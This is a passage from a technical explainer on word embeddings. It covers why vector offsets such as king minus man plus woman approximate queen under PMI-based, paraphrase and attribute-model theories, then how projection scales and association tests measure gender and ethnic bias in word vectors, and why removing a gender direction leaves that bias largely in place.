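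Take any word *x* and compare how often it turns up near king with how often it turns up near queen. The assumption is that this ratio is about the same as the ratio for man and woman:

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{king})}{p(x\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(x\mid\text{man})}{p(x\mid\text{woman})}$$

Here p(x | king) is the share of king's neighbours that are the word *x*. Suppose "beard" makes up 6 in every 100,000 of king's neighbours and 1 in every 100,000 of queen's, and the figures for man and woman are 12 and 2. The king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios are then both 6. "Throne" is much more common near king and queen than near man and woman, but both of its ratios are 1 if it is as common near king as near queen, and as common near man as near woman.

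The parallelogram follows by algebra. The PMI of king and *x* is the logarithm of p(x | king)/p(x). Taking logarithms of both ratios therefore gives a statement about PMI, because p(x) cancels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},x)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},x)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},x)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},x)$$

Now suppose the word vectors have enough numbers to reproduce the whole PMI table, so that the dot product of a word's vector *w* with a neighbour's vector *c* equals their PMI. (Skip-gram also subtracts log *k*, but that cancels too.) Then for every *x*,

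$$(w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{man}}+w_{\text{woman}})\cdot c_x=0$$

The vector in brackets is at right angles to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors together span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so king minus man plus woman equals queen exactly.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this derivation does not establish how closely the ratios match in real text, how many numbers per word the argument needs, or whether a model learns some analogies before others. The derivation also assumes that the ratios match, which is most of what needs explaining.

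### Random walks and folded parallelograms

In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tried to derive the regularity from a model of how people produce text. In their model, text follows a random walk through a space of meanings, and words close together in that space tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two vectors equals the words' PMI, and departures from the matching ratios stay small enough for the parallelogram to hold.

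The even spread is the weak point because it implies that all the main patterns in the PMI table are equally strong, whereas Korchinski and colleagues found that their strengths vary widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019) add in *Analogies Explained* that the model uses the same vector for a word as target and as neighbour. This can only produce a table that is positive semi-definite, and PMI tables from ordinary text are not.

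In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst proposed a more geometric account, which connects the lengths of vectors to a version of PMI adjusted for how often two words occur together. Allen and Hospedales, who had a rival theory, object that opposite sides of equal length are not enough for the proof. Folding a square sheet of paper along its diagonal, for example, keeps the edges the same length, but the corners no longer lie in one plane and the opposite edges are no longer parallel. The account therefore also depends on the four words lying in a plane, which is unlikely when real offsets are so far from parallel.

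### Analogies as paraphrases

Another group of theories starts from paraphrase. In 2017 Alex Gittens and colleagues treated a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if it has the same neighbours as those words do when they appear together. For example, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" are distributed like the words around "man" and "royal" when the two appear together. Adding the vectors for "man" and "royal" should then give a vector close to the one for "king".

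According to Allen and Hospedales, that work relied on three assumptions that fail in practice: that all words are equally common, that word2vec learns the probability of a neighbour given a word (negative sampling changes what it learns), and that probabilities involving three or more words are zero. Their version drops these assumptions and extends the idea to analogies. It treats "man is to king" as a change of context, and the analogy holds if the same change leads from woman to queen. This requires the pair {king, woman} to have the same neighbours as {queen, man}.

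They then wrote down exactly how far the arithmetic misses. For every word *x*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},x)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},x)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},x)+\mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},x)+\rho_x+(\sigma_x-\sigma^*_x)-(\tau-\tau^*)$$

The error terms are

$$\rho_x=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{queen, man})}{p(x\mid\text{king, woman})},\quad \sigma_x=\log\frac{p(\text{king, woman}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)\,p(\text{woman}\mid x)},\quad \tau=\log\frac{p(\text{king, woman})}{p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman})}$$

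The paraphrase error ρ is zero when the two pairs have the same neighbours. The dependence errors, σ and τ, measure whether king and woman occur together more often than chance, either near *x* or in general. The starred versions do the same for queen and man, so these errors cancel if the two pairs are equally dependent.

This equation is true of any four words. It would still be true if carrot replaced queen, but the errors would be larger. The theory therefore depends on the claim that the paraphrase error is small when an analogy is good. Allen and Hospedales also acknowledge that the arithmetic can land near a word that is not a paraphrase, because large errors happen to cancel or because the compression into a few hundred numbers discards them.

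Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured these errors. They trained skip-gram on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and chose settings that brought it as close as possible to factorising the PMI table. They first checked whether the vectors were roughly a linear function of the PMI rows, as the theory requires. The correlation between the real vectors and a linear estimate averaged 0.64, which they accepted as possibly good enough.

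The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs for BATS, such as king with woman, appeared together within a window of five words. The error terms are undefined for the rest. Yet the vectors, trained on the same text with the same window, did about as well on BATS as such vectors usually do.

For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs that can be made from the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely their neighbours matched. The correct pair should have been near the top, but its average rank was between about 700,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation. In one inflectional relation the median rank was 1.6 million. This is within the closest 2% of pairs, so the paraphrases were better than random ones, but over a million wrong pairs matched more closely.

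Counts of three words together are sparse in a corpus of this size, and a larger one might give smaller errors. The explanation would still be inadequate, because skip-gram worked without a larger corpus. Judging by the algebra, it didn't need one because the probability of king and woman occurring together appears in ρ, σ and τ but cancels when they are added. Whether the parallelogram closes therefore depends only on how each of the four words occurs with *x*, which a program can learn without seeing any sentence that contains both king and woman.

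### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues instead explain the matching ratios by describing each word as a list of attributes, as some psychologists do. In the simplest version, each attribute has one of two values, +1 or −1, which might stand for royal or not royal, or for female or male. With *d* attributes there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible words, and the researchers begin by assuming that all of them exist.

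Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If two words share its value, it multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1 + *s*, and if they differ, by 1 − *s*. The strength *s* lies between 0 and 1. (The full model also allows one value to be rarer than the other.) Writing α for the attribute values, the ratio of the observed rate to the chance rate is

$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\bigr)$$

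and PMI is the logarithm of *M*. The ratios now match exactly. King and queen differ only in gender, so the other factors cancel when one divides their rates of co-occurrence with *x*, and the same happens for man and woman.

Two attributes are enough for an analogy. Let royalty have strength 0.5 and gender 0.3. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so their entry is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. The whole table is:

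| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| woman | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| king | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| queen | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

To get word vectors from this table, Korchinski and colleagues find its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that comes out of multiplication by the table unchanged except for a constant factor, its eigenvalue. For example, give man and woman −1 and king and queen +1. Multiplying the first row by this list gives −1.95 − 1.05 + 0.65 + 0.35 = −2, which is twice man's entry. The other rows work in the same way, so the eigenvalue is 2. There are four such patterns:

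| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Each pattern supplies one coordinate of every word vector, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues come first. Multiplying each pattern's entries by half the square root of its eigenvalue makes the dot products of the vectors match the table. The four coordinates then have sizes 1, 0.707, 0.548 and 0.387.

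With two numbers per word, king and queen are both (1, 0.707), and man and woman are both (1, −0.707). The vectors record royalty but not gender, so the offset from man to woman is zero.

A third number separates king from queen and man from woman. King becomes (1, 0.707, −0.548), man (1, −0.707, −0.548) and woman (1, −0.707, 0.548). King minus man plus woman is (1, 0.707, 0.548), which is exactly the vector for queen.

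With a fourth coordinate, the four words no longer form a parallelogram. This coordinate is −0.387 for king, 0.387 for man and −0.387 for woman, so king − man + woman gives −1.162, while queen has 0.387. Going from man to woman lowers the coordinate, but going from king to queen raises it, because it represents the product of the two attributes. The result is now closer to king than to queen, even though the vectors reproduce the table perfectly.

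### Why taking logarithms helps

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so in log *M* each attribute contributes separately. For one attribute, the contribution is log(1 + *s*) if the words share its value and log(1 − *s*) if they don't. Both cases fit into one formula:

$$\delta+\gamma\,\alpha_i\alpha_j,\qquad \delta=\tfrac12\log(1-s^2),\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

No term in the sum multiplies royalty by gender, so in the example log *M* has an eigenvalue of exactly zero for their product, compared with 2.20 for royalty and 1.24 for gender. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of −0.76, but it is the same for every word, so it cancels in every offset. Vectors from log *M* therefore have no fourth coordinate to make the analogy inexact.

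The difference between *M* and log *M* grows with the number of attributes. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and *M* can have 256 patterns, most of which record products of several attributes, whereas log *M* has at most nine patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. A product in *M* can also enter the vectors before a single attribute does. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so it enters well before the third attribute. In simulations with eight attributes, vectors from log *M* solved every analogy once they had eight numbers, whatever the strengths. Vectors from *M* were reliable only when the strengths were nearly equal, and then only at certain vector sizes.

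### Checks on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built the same tables from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and evaluated them on the Google test set. They added 0.01 to every entry to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Log *M* did better than *M*, as the model predicts, and its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions.

For each relation, they also set the entries for its own word pairs in the logarithmic table to zero, as if king and queen occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. Accuracy hardly fell, as they had predicted, and this result is harder to explain in other ways. An earlier experiment by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues went further by deleting the sentences that contained both words of a pair, and the analogies still worked.

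With eight attributes, the model's table has 65,536 entries, and only 256 of them (0.4%) are for pairs that differ in gender alone. The gender pattern depends on the whole table, so erasing those entries makes little difference. The offset between "king" and "queen" comes from how often each occurs with "beard", "dress", "he", "she" and thousands of other words, and hardly at all from sentences that contain both words.

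For the same reason, the patterns can persist despite a lot of noise and many missing words. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added random errors to the rest. Analogies still worked very well with twelve or more dimensions, but adding many more dimensions eventually ruined the analogies because the extra coordinates contained only the errors.

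These results support the model's consequences more directly than its main assumption. No one has a list of the attributes that English words have, and a word like "bank" would need a different list for each of its meanings. The assumption that attributes act independently also nearly restates the matching ratios. The model does add an account of how many dimensions an analogy needs, why more dimensions can hurt, and why the pairs themselves are not needed.

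### What training learns first

The advantage of logarithms is less clear in real text. When Karkada and colleagues used least squares to compress an unmodified PMI table into 200 numbers per word, the vectors solved only 8.4% of the Google analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same two billion words of Wikipedia. The low score was due to rare pairs, whose hugely negative PMI values account for most of the squared error that the method minimizes. Replacing negative values with zero raised the score to 50.6%.

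The quantity that replaces PMI in their simplified version of word2vec scored 66.3%. It equals 2(*M* − 1)/(*M* + 1), which is close to log *M* when *M* is near 1 but never falls below −2. For the king and queen table, its eigenvalues are 2.08 for royalty, 1.13 for gender and 0.06 for their product. The product, which is the unwanted fourth pattern, comes back at only a tenth of its strength in *M*.

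Karkada and colleagues also worked out the order in which their simplified model learns. If training starts from very small random numbers, each pattern stays negligible for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. A pattern with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is its size at the start. With ε at 0.0001, royalty would appear after 4.8 units of time, gender after 8.2, and their product after about 112. In between the first two, the model has learned that king and queen are royal but still gives them the same vector. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

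On Wikipedia, the strongest patterns were broad topics. The words closest to the first pattern were personal names such as Jones, Scott and Gary. Those closest to the second were about government, and those closest to the third were about geography. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words had nothing obvious in common.

An offset such as the one from "going" to "went" combines a few strong patterns with many weak ones. For this relation, several of the strong patterns concerned history or change over time. Articles about the past use past tenses, so part of the model's tense direction comes from historical subject matter.

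This also helps to explain why real offsets are only weakly parallel. Karkada and colleagues compared the offsets of about 30 word pairs for each relation and found one shared direction plus what looked like random noise. As they added dimensions, the shared direction first became clearer, and then noise from the later patterns began to obscure it. Analogy scores can still stay high, because words also move further apart in a larger space. Tokyo may remain the nearest word to Japan plus Paris minus France even though the sum is further from it than before.

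### Months in a circle, animals on a tree

Attributes with two values can describe gender or number, but not time or place. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words that lie along a continuous scale. They found that how often the names of two months appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart the months are in the year, so the row for February in the co-occurrence table is roughly the row for January shifted by one place.

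The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. After the constant pattern, the strongest pair is a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year. Using these two as coordinates puts the months in a circle. Weaker pairs complete two or more cycles per year and bend the circle into further dimensions. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve.

If the months are spaced evenly around a circle, the offsets from one month to the next do not line up, because each is turned 30 degrees from the last. The offset from January to February is at right angles to the one from April to May and points the opposite way to the one from July to August. The average of all twelve is zero. A test for parallel offsets would find no relation, although the months are in perfect order. Something similar may happen in large language models. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space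 Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that offsets between words for states of water were nearly at right angles to the matching offsets in degrees Celsius, though the two sets of offsets had similar internal arrangements.

In an even stricter version of the deletion test, Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from Wikipedia data on 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

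In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the approach to categories within categories. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree by linking each one to a more general noun, such as bird to animal and animal to organism. Words closer together on this tree occur together more often. On the scale that runs from −2 to 2, their fitted curve gives 0.57 for bird and animal, 0.17 for bird and fish, and 0.01 for bird and flower.

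If co-occurrence depends only on distance along a symmetrical tree, the strongest patterns separate the largest branches. For example, one pattern divides plants from animals, and the next ones divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart confirmed this order in word2vec vectors for many small trees of words by comparing them with trees whose labels they had shuffled. They had to choose trees in which every branch splits in two and words with only one meaning among the candidates, so the fit is probably looser for ordinary vocabulary.

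Nava and Wyart found the same arrangement in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier observed that the step from a category to a subcategory, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the vector for the category itself. They explained this as useful to the model, because it could then change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-right angles from their co-occurrence curve alone. The arrangement is therefore not evidence that Gemma uses it, although Gemma may still do so.

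### What a regular offset tells a person

If the offsets for a relation line up better than those of shuffled pairs, one can infer that swapping one word of a pair for the other changes the surrounding words in a similar way throughout the corpus. This is a discovery about the text, and often about the world it describes.

But the vectors cannot distinguish what is true from what people write. Suppose most of the articles in a corpus mistakenly described Sydney as the capital of Australia and wrote about its parliament and embassies. The offset from France to Paris would then lead from Australia to Sydney, as regularly as if Sydney were the capital. Correct results can also come from patterns in the writing. The program can put the months in order because people write about skiing and beaches at different times of year. It doesn't need a calendar to do this, and the circle that the months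 form doesn't show that it has the concept of one.

A regular offset also does not show that the model reasons by analogy. Skip-gram never subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" during training. A person does that afterwards, and it works because the logarithm turns independent effects on co-occurrence into sums.

Names for the patterns also need separate evidence. If royalty and gender both had a strength of 0.4 in the example, their eigenvalues would be equal, and any mixture of the two patterns would be equally valid. Adding them, for instance, gives −2 for man, 2 for queen and 0 for both woman and king. English has no word for this coordinate, but the offsets would still form a perfect parallelogram if it were used.

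Someone who has the corpus can check a proposed name for an offset by counting the words that appear near each word in the pair. If the offset from "king" to "queen" reflects gender, the words that appear more often near "queen" than near "king" should also appear more often near "woman" than near "man", and near "actress" than near "actor". If the words whose counts differ are mostly about rock music or chess, the offset reflects something else.

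## What word vectors show about a text and what they leave out

An offset can also serve as a scale. Researchers pick two words with opposite meanings, such as small and big, subtract the vector for small from the vector for big, and measure how far other words lie along the resulting direction. If the scale works, it should put whale above horse and horse above mouse, although no one gave the program the animals' sizes.

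### Placing words on a scale

The score of a word *x* on this scale is its dot product with the offset:

$$x\cdot(\text{big}-\text{small})=x\cdot\text{big}-x\cdot\text{small}$$

The score is the difference between the word's similarity to "big" and its similarity to "small". Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) call this method semantic projection in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. The method is useful because two words can be close on one scale and far apart on another. For example, a dolphin and an alligator are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine between their vectors cannot represent both facts.

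Grand and colleagues used three words for each end of a scale (large, big and huge against small, little and tiny) and averaged the nine differences between their vectors. Their main results use GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. They chose 420 objects in nine categories, including animals, clothing, cities and first names, and 17 properties, such as size, danger and cost. They tested 52 combinations of category and property, because many others make no sense (names have no temperature, for example). For each combination, 25 people rated the objects on sliders labelled at each end with the same words that defined the scale.

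The median correlation between the scales and the average human ratings was 0.47. The scales put 65% of pairs of objects in the same order as people did, where guessing would get 50%. Results varied widely between properties, as these correlations show:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings, by category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
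| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. When Grand and colleagues split the raters in half, the two groups' ratings typically correlated at 0.94.

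The results for animals suggest another explanation. The size scale correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of size, but the weight scale correlated at only 0.07 with their ratings of weight. Big animals are mostly heavy, so the size scale would probably have predicted weight quite well. The vectors therefore seem to have contained information about weight that the weight scale missed. One possible reason is that words for weight have other uses, as in heavy traffic and light blue. A failed projection is thus weak evidence that the vectors lack a property, just as a failed analogy is weak evidence that they lack a relation.

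### Opposites lie close together

Training gives opposites such as "big" and "small" similar vectors because they appear near similar words. A coat can be too big or too small, and people write about big towns and small towns in much the same way.

An example with two numbers per word shows how shared contexts can obscure a difference in size. Let *big* be (5, 1) and *small* be (5, −1), where the first number reflects the contexts they share and the second reflects size. Their cosine similarity is 24/26, or 0.92. Let *mouse* be (4.5, −0.6) and *elephant* be (3, 0.8). The dot product with *big* is 21.9 for *mouse* and 15.8 for *elephant*, so ranking by this product puts the mouse above the elephant. Subtracting *small* from *big* gives (0, 2), and the dot product with that vector is −1.2 for *mouse* and 1.6 for *elephant*, which puts them in the correct order.

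Real vectors give similar results. When Grand and colleagues projected the objects onto one end of each scale instead of onto the difference between the two ends, the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06.

A high cosine similarity between two words' vectors shows that people use the words in similar contexts, but the words may still have opposite meanings. A program that replaced words with their nearest neighbours could turn "the patient's condition improved" into "the patient's condition worsened".

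### Gender scales and association tests

The best-known scale runs from "he" to "she". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected occupations onto it using Google's word2vec vectors, trained on news articles. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were nearest the "he" end. Ten online workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scale. GloVe vectors trained on web pages put the occupations in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81), so the result doesn't depend on one newspaper corpus or one training method.

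In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned such comparisons into a statistical test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association.

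The version for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y* (flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B* (pleasant and unpleasant). The association of one word *w* is

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

This is nearly the same as the word's position on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The effect size compares the two lists of targets:

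$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the program repeatedly splits all the target words into two new lists of equal size and counts how often the new lists differ more than the original ones.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They found every association they looked for, including these:

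| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science and arts | male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young and old people's names | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

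The two columns of numbers are not comparable, as Caliskan and colleagues point out, because the subjects in the second are words. The effect size is also easy to misread because of its formula. Suppose two flowers have associations of 0.011 and 0.009, and two insects have −0.009 and −0.011. The means differ by only 0.02, but the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the effect size is about 2. If all four associations were ten times larger, the effect size would be the same. The highest possible value is 2 when the lists are equally long. The 1.81 for careers and families therefore means that the male and female names hardly overlap on this scale, but it does not measure how far apart they are.

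In an earlier experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. Caliskan and colleagues tested names from that experiment and got effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. These results are consistent with employers having absorbed the associations found in text, but they do not show that the associations caused the employers' decisions.

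### Comparing the vectors with the census

Some of these associations are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender association of 50 occupations with the share of women who worked in them in the United States in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade, trained on books and other texts from that decade. For each occupation, they measured the difference between its average distance from words for women and its average distance from words for men, then compared the result with census figures.

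In the Google News vectors, the share of women in an occupation accounted for 49.9% of the variation in this measure. In the historical vectors, it accounted for less, but at least 12.3% in every decade. The average over all occupations followed the census more closely, and it moved steadily towards neutral from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more occupations. A given score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade, since a single line fitted to all the decades explained 23.6% of the variation, and allowing a separate adjustment for each decade raised this only to 29.8%.

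The measure worked less well for ethnic groups, which Garg and colleagues represented by common surnames. Census data explained 27.9% of the variation between occupations for Hispanic Americans and 6.5% for Asian Americans. Garg and colleagues could not include Black Americans because Black and White Americans share many surnames.

The vectors probably match the census because stereotypes about occupations do. Where the stereotypes and the employment figures differ, the vectors tend to be closer to the stereotypes. In an earlier version of the study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) also had ratings of how stereotypically male or female people considered each occupation. Separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the vectors, and the employment figures explained 41%. When the researchers used both together, only the ratings still contributed significantly.

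Writers also leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", because people mention a nurse's sex mainly when it surprises them. Counting these phrases would suggest that most nurses are men. Word vectors partly avoid this problem because they draw on all the words around "nurse", and they place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male". But they can't capture a fact that has no effect on the surrounding words.

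### The famous biased analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues became better known for their analogies than for their scale. Their program looked for pairs of words whose offset pointed the same way as the one from he to she, and it produced 150 pairs. At least half of the ten judges considered 72 of them appropriate, such as king and queen, and 29 stereotyped, such as surgeon and nurse. The paper's title comes from another analogy, in which man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker.

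Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reran such analogies with 3CosAdd but let the program return one of the input words. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the program returned "computer programmer" first and "homemaker" second. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", it returned "doctor" first and "nurse" second.

Other examples did not come second either. Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported "she is to lovely as he is to brilliant", but brilliant was only tenth, after lovely, magnificent and a series of similar words. In a different paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported "Asian is to engineer as Black is to killer", though killer came 39th and the first answers were operator, jockey and technician. They had picked striking examples by hand from the top of each list. In an earlier version of their paper, they had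 accidentally asked the questions the wrong way round and still found answers that looked biased.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "computer programmer" with "programmer", "homemaker" dropped from second place to 165th, and with "coder" it dropped to 13,374th. If the analogy reflected a general belief about women and computing in the corpus, near-synonyms should have given similar results.

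Nissim and colleagues blame the missing words, such as magnificent, on a threshold that excluded answers too close to the starting word. The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues published instead excludes pairs that are too far apart, then ranks the rest by the direction of their offset, as PairDirection does. A repeated word has no offset, so it can never appear, and a near-synonym ranks highly only if the small difference between the two words lies along the gender direction. The criticism still holds, but for a different reason. The program searched for pairs that differed by gender, so its output could not show that a word had no gendered counterpart.

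However, Linzen found that 3CosAdd returns the starting word for almost any question when the rules allow it, so the answer "doctor" is not evidence that the vectors are unbiased. The longer lists of answers are more informative. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the top ten included gynecologist, nurse, pediatrician and midwife. When the researchers swapped man and woman, the list included surgeon, cardiologist and neurosurgeon. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, but they object to using single analogies as proof.

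### Removing the gender direction

If gender were a single direction, one could delete it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, and found the direction *g* that best summarised their offsets. From each word that should be neutral, such as nurse, they subtracted the part that lay along *g*:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" removes the gender component from the vectors of neutral words such as nurse and rescales the result to length 1. It also adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that a neutral word like babysit is equally far from both. Nurse then has a score of exactly zero on the gender scale.

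Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether this had removed the bias or only the means of measuring it. They examined these vectors and a second set from Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had changed GloVe's training so that most of the information about gender went into the last number of each vector. Users could then delete that number.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 words most strongly associated with each gender before the treatment, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words to predict which gender each had been associated with, then tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would be right half the time.

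| Vectors | Accuracy without the treatment | Accuracy with the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, treated by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, treated by Zhao and colleagues' method | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The words also stayed in the same groups. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male or female. For the word2vec vectors, the correlation between this share and the original gender score was 0.741 before the treatment and 0.686 after.

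Simple arithmetic shows why so little changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average cosine between an occupation and the gender direction, ignoring its sign, was 0.08. Take two occupations that both have a cosine of 0.08 with *g* and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. After the treatment, their cosine is

$$\frac{0.5-0.08^2}{1-0.08^2}\approx 0.497$$

Even if both words had a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction, removing that direction would only lower the cosine between them to 0.45. The other 299 dimensions still encode the topics, occupations and hobbies that writers associate with women or men.

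Removing the gender direction weakened some indirect associations. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the removal reduced its similarity to "softball" by 67%. For "bookkeeper", the reduction was only 20%.

Gonen and Goldberg's result shows that a program, such as one that learns to sort résumés from past hiring decisions, could recover the associations. They did not test whether such a program would do so, or how much harm would result. Erasing everything that predicts gender would not make sense. As Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are similar for a good reason. More narrowly, Gonen and Goldberg's experiment does establish that a score of zero on a scale cannot show that a property is absent from the vectors.

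### How pole words and word frequency change the answer

The choice of pole words, the words at the ends of a scale, affects every score. For each property, Grand and colleagues compared the line between one pair of opposites with the average of the other eight lines. The average cosine was 0.533, an angle of about 58 degrees. Some of those lines share a word, which makes them more alike than if the words had been chosen independently. Lines for different properties were much less alike, with an average cosine of 0.095. So "big minus small" and "huge minus tiny" measure related things, but a study using only one of them could get noticeably different results from a study using the other.

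Even for gender, which has unusually clear pole words, how well words are classified depends on the pair used. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked online workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and checked whether each word was closer to the correct member of a pair. The pair "herself-himself" classified 93% of them correctly, while "Mary-John" managed only 75%. For words the workers considered stereotypes, "Mary-John" classified 87% correctly and "female-male" 75%. The word "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest may come from phrases such as "male nurse".

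A word's frequency can also affect its score, whatever its meaning. A rare word appears in few contexts, so chance has more influence on its vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector for a rare name is the sum of two equally long parts, one that reflects its use and one that is random. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given word's vector. This part adds almost nothing to the dot products, but it makes the name's vector 1.41 times as long, so all its cosines fall to about 71% of what they would be without the random part.

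Differences in word frequency can produce an apparent bias. Suppose two groups of names occur in equally pleasant contexts and should both have an association of 0.10 with pleasant words. If the names in one group are rare, their association falls to about 0.07, and the test finds a difference that reflects only frequency. The same can happen when the words at one end of a scale are rarer than those at the other. A word that should have a cosine of 0.40 with both ends will have one of 0.28 with the rarer end, so it will appear to lean towards the more common one.

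Caliskan and colleagues left out African American names that were too rare in their corpus, and removed the same number of European American names at random. This kept the lists the same length but did not match the frequencies of the remaining names. Noise from low frequency shrinks associations towards zero without reversing them, so it would not explain why a group of names was closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. The published effect size cannot show whether this happened, because it measures only the difference between the groups.

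### The case for using the scales anyway

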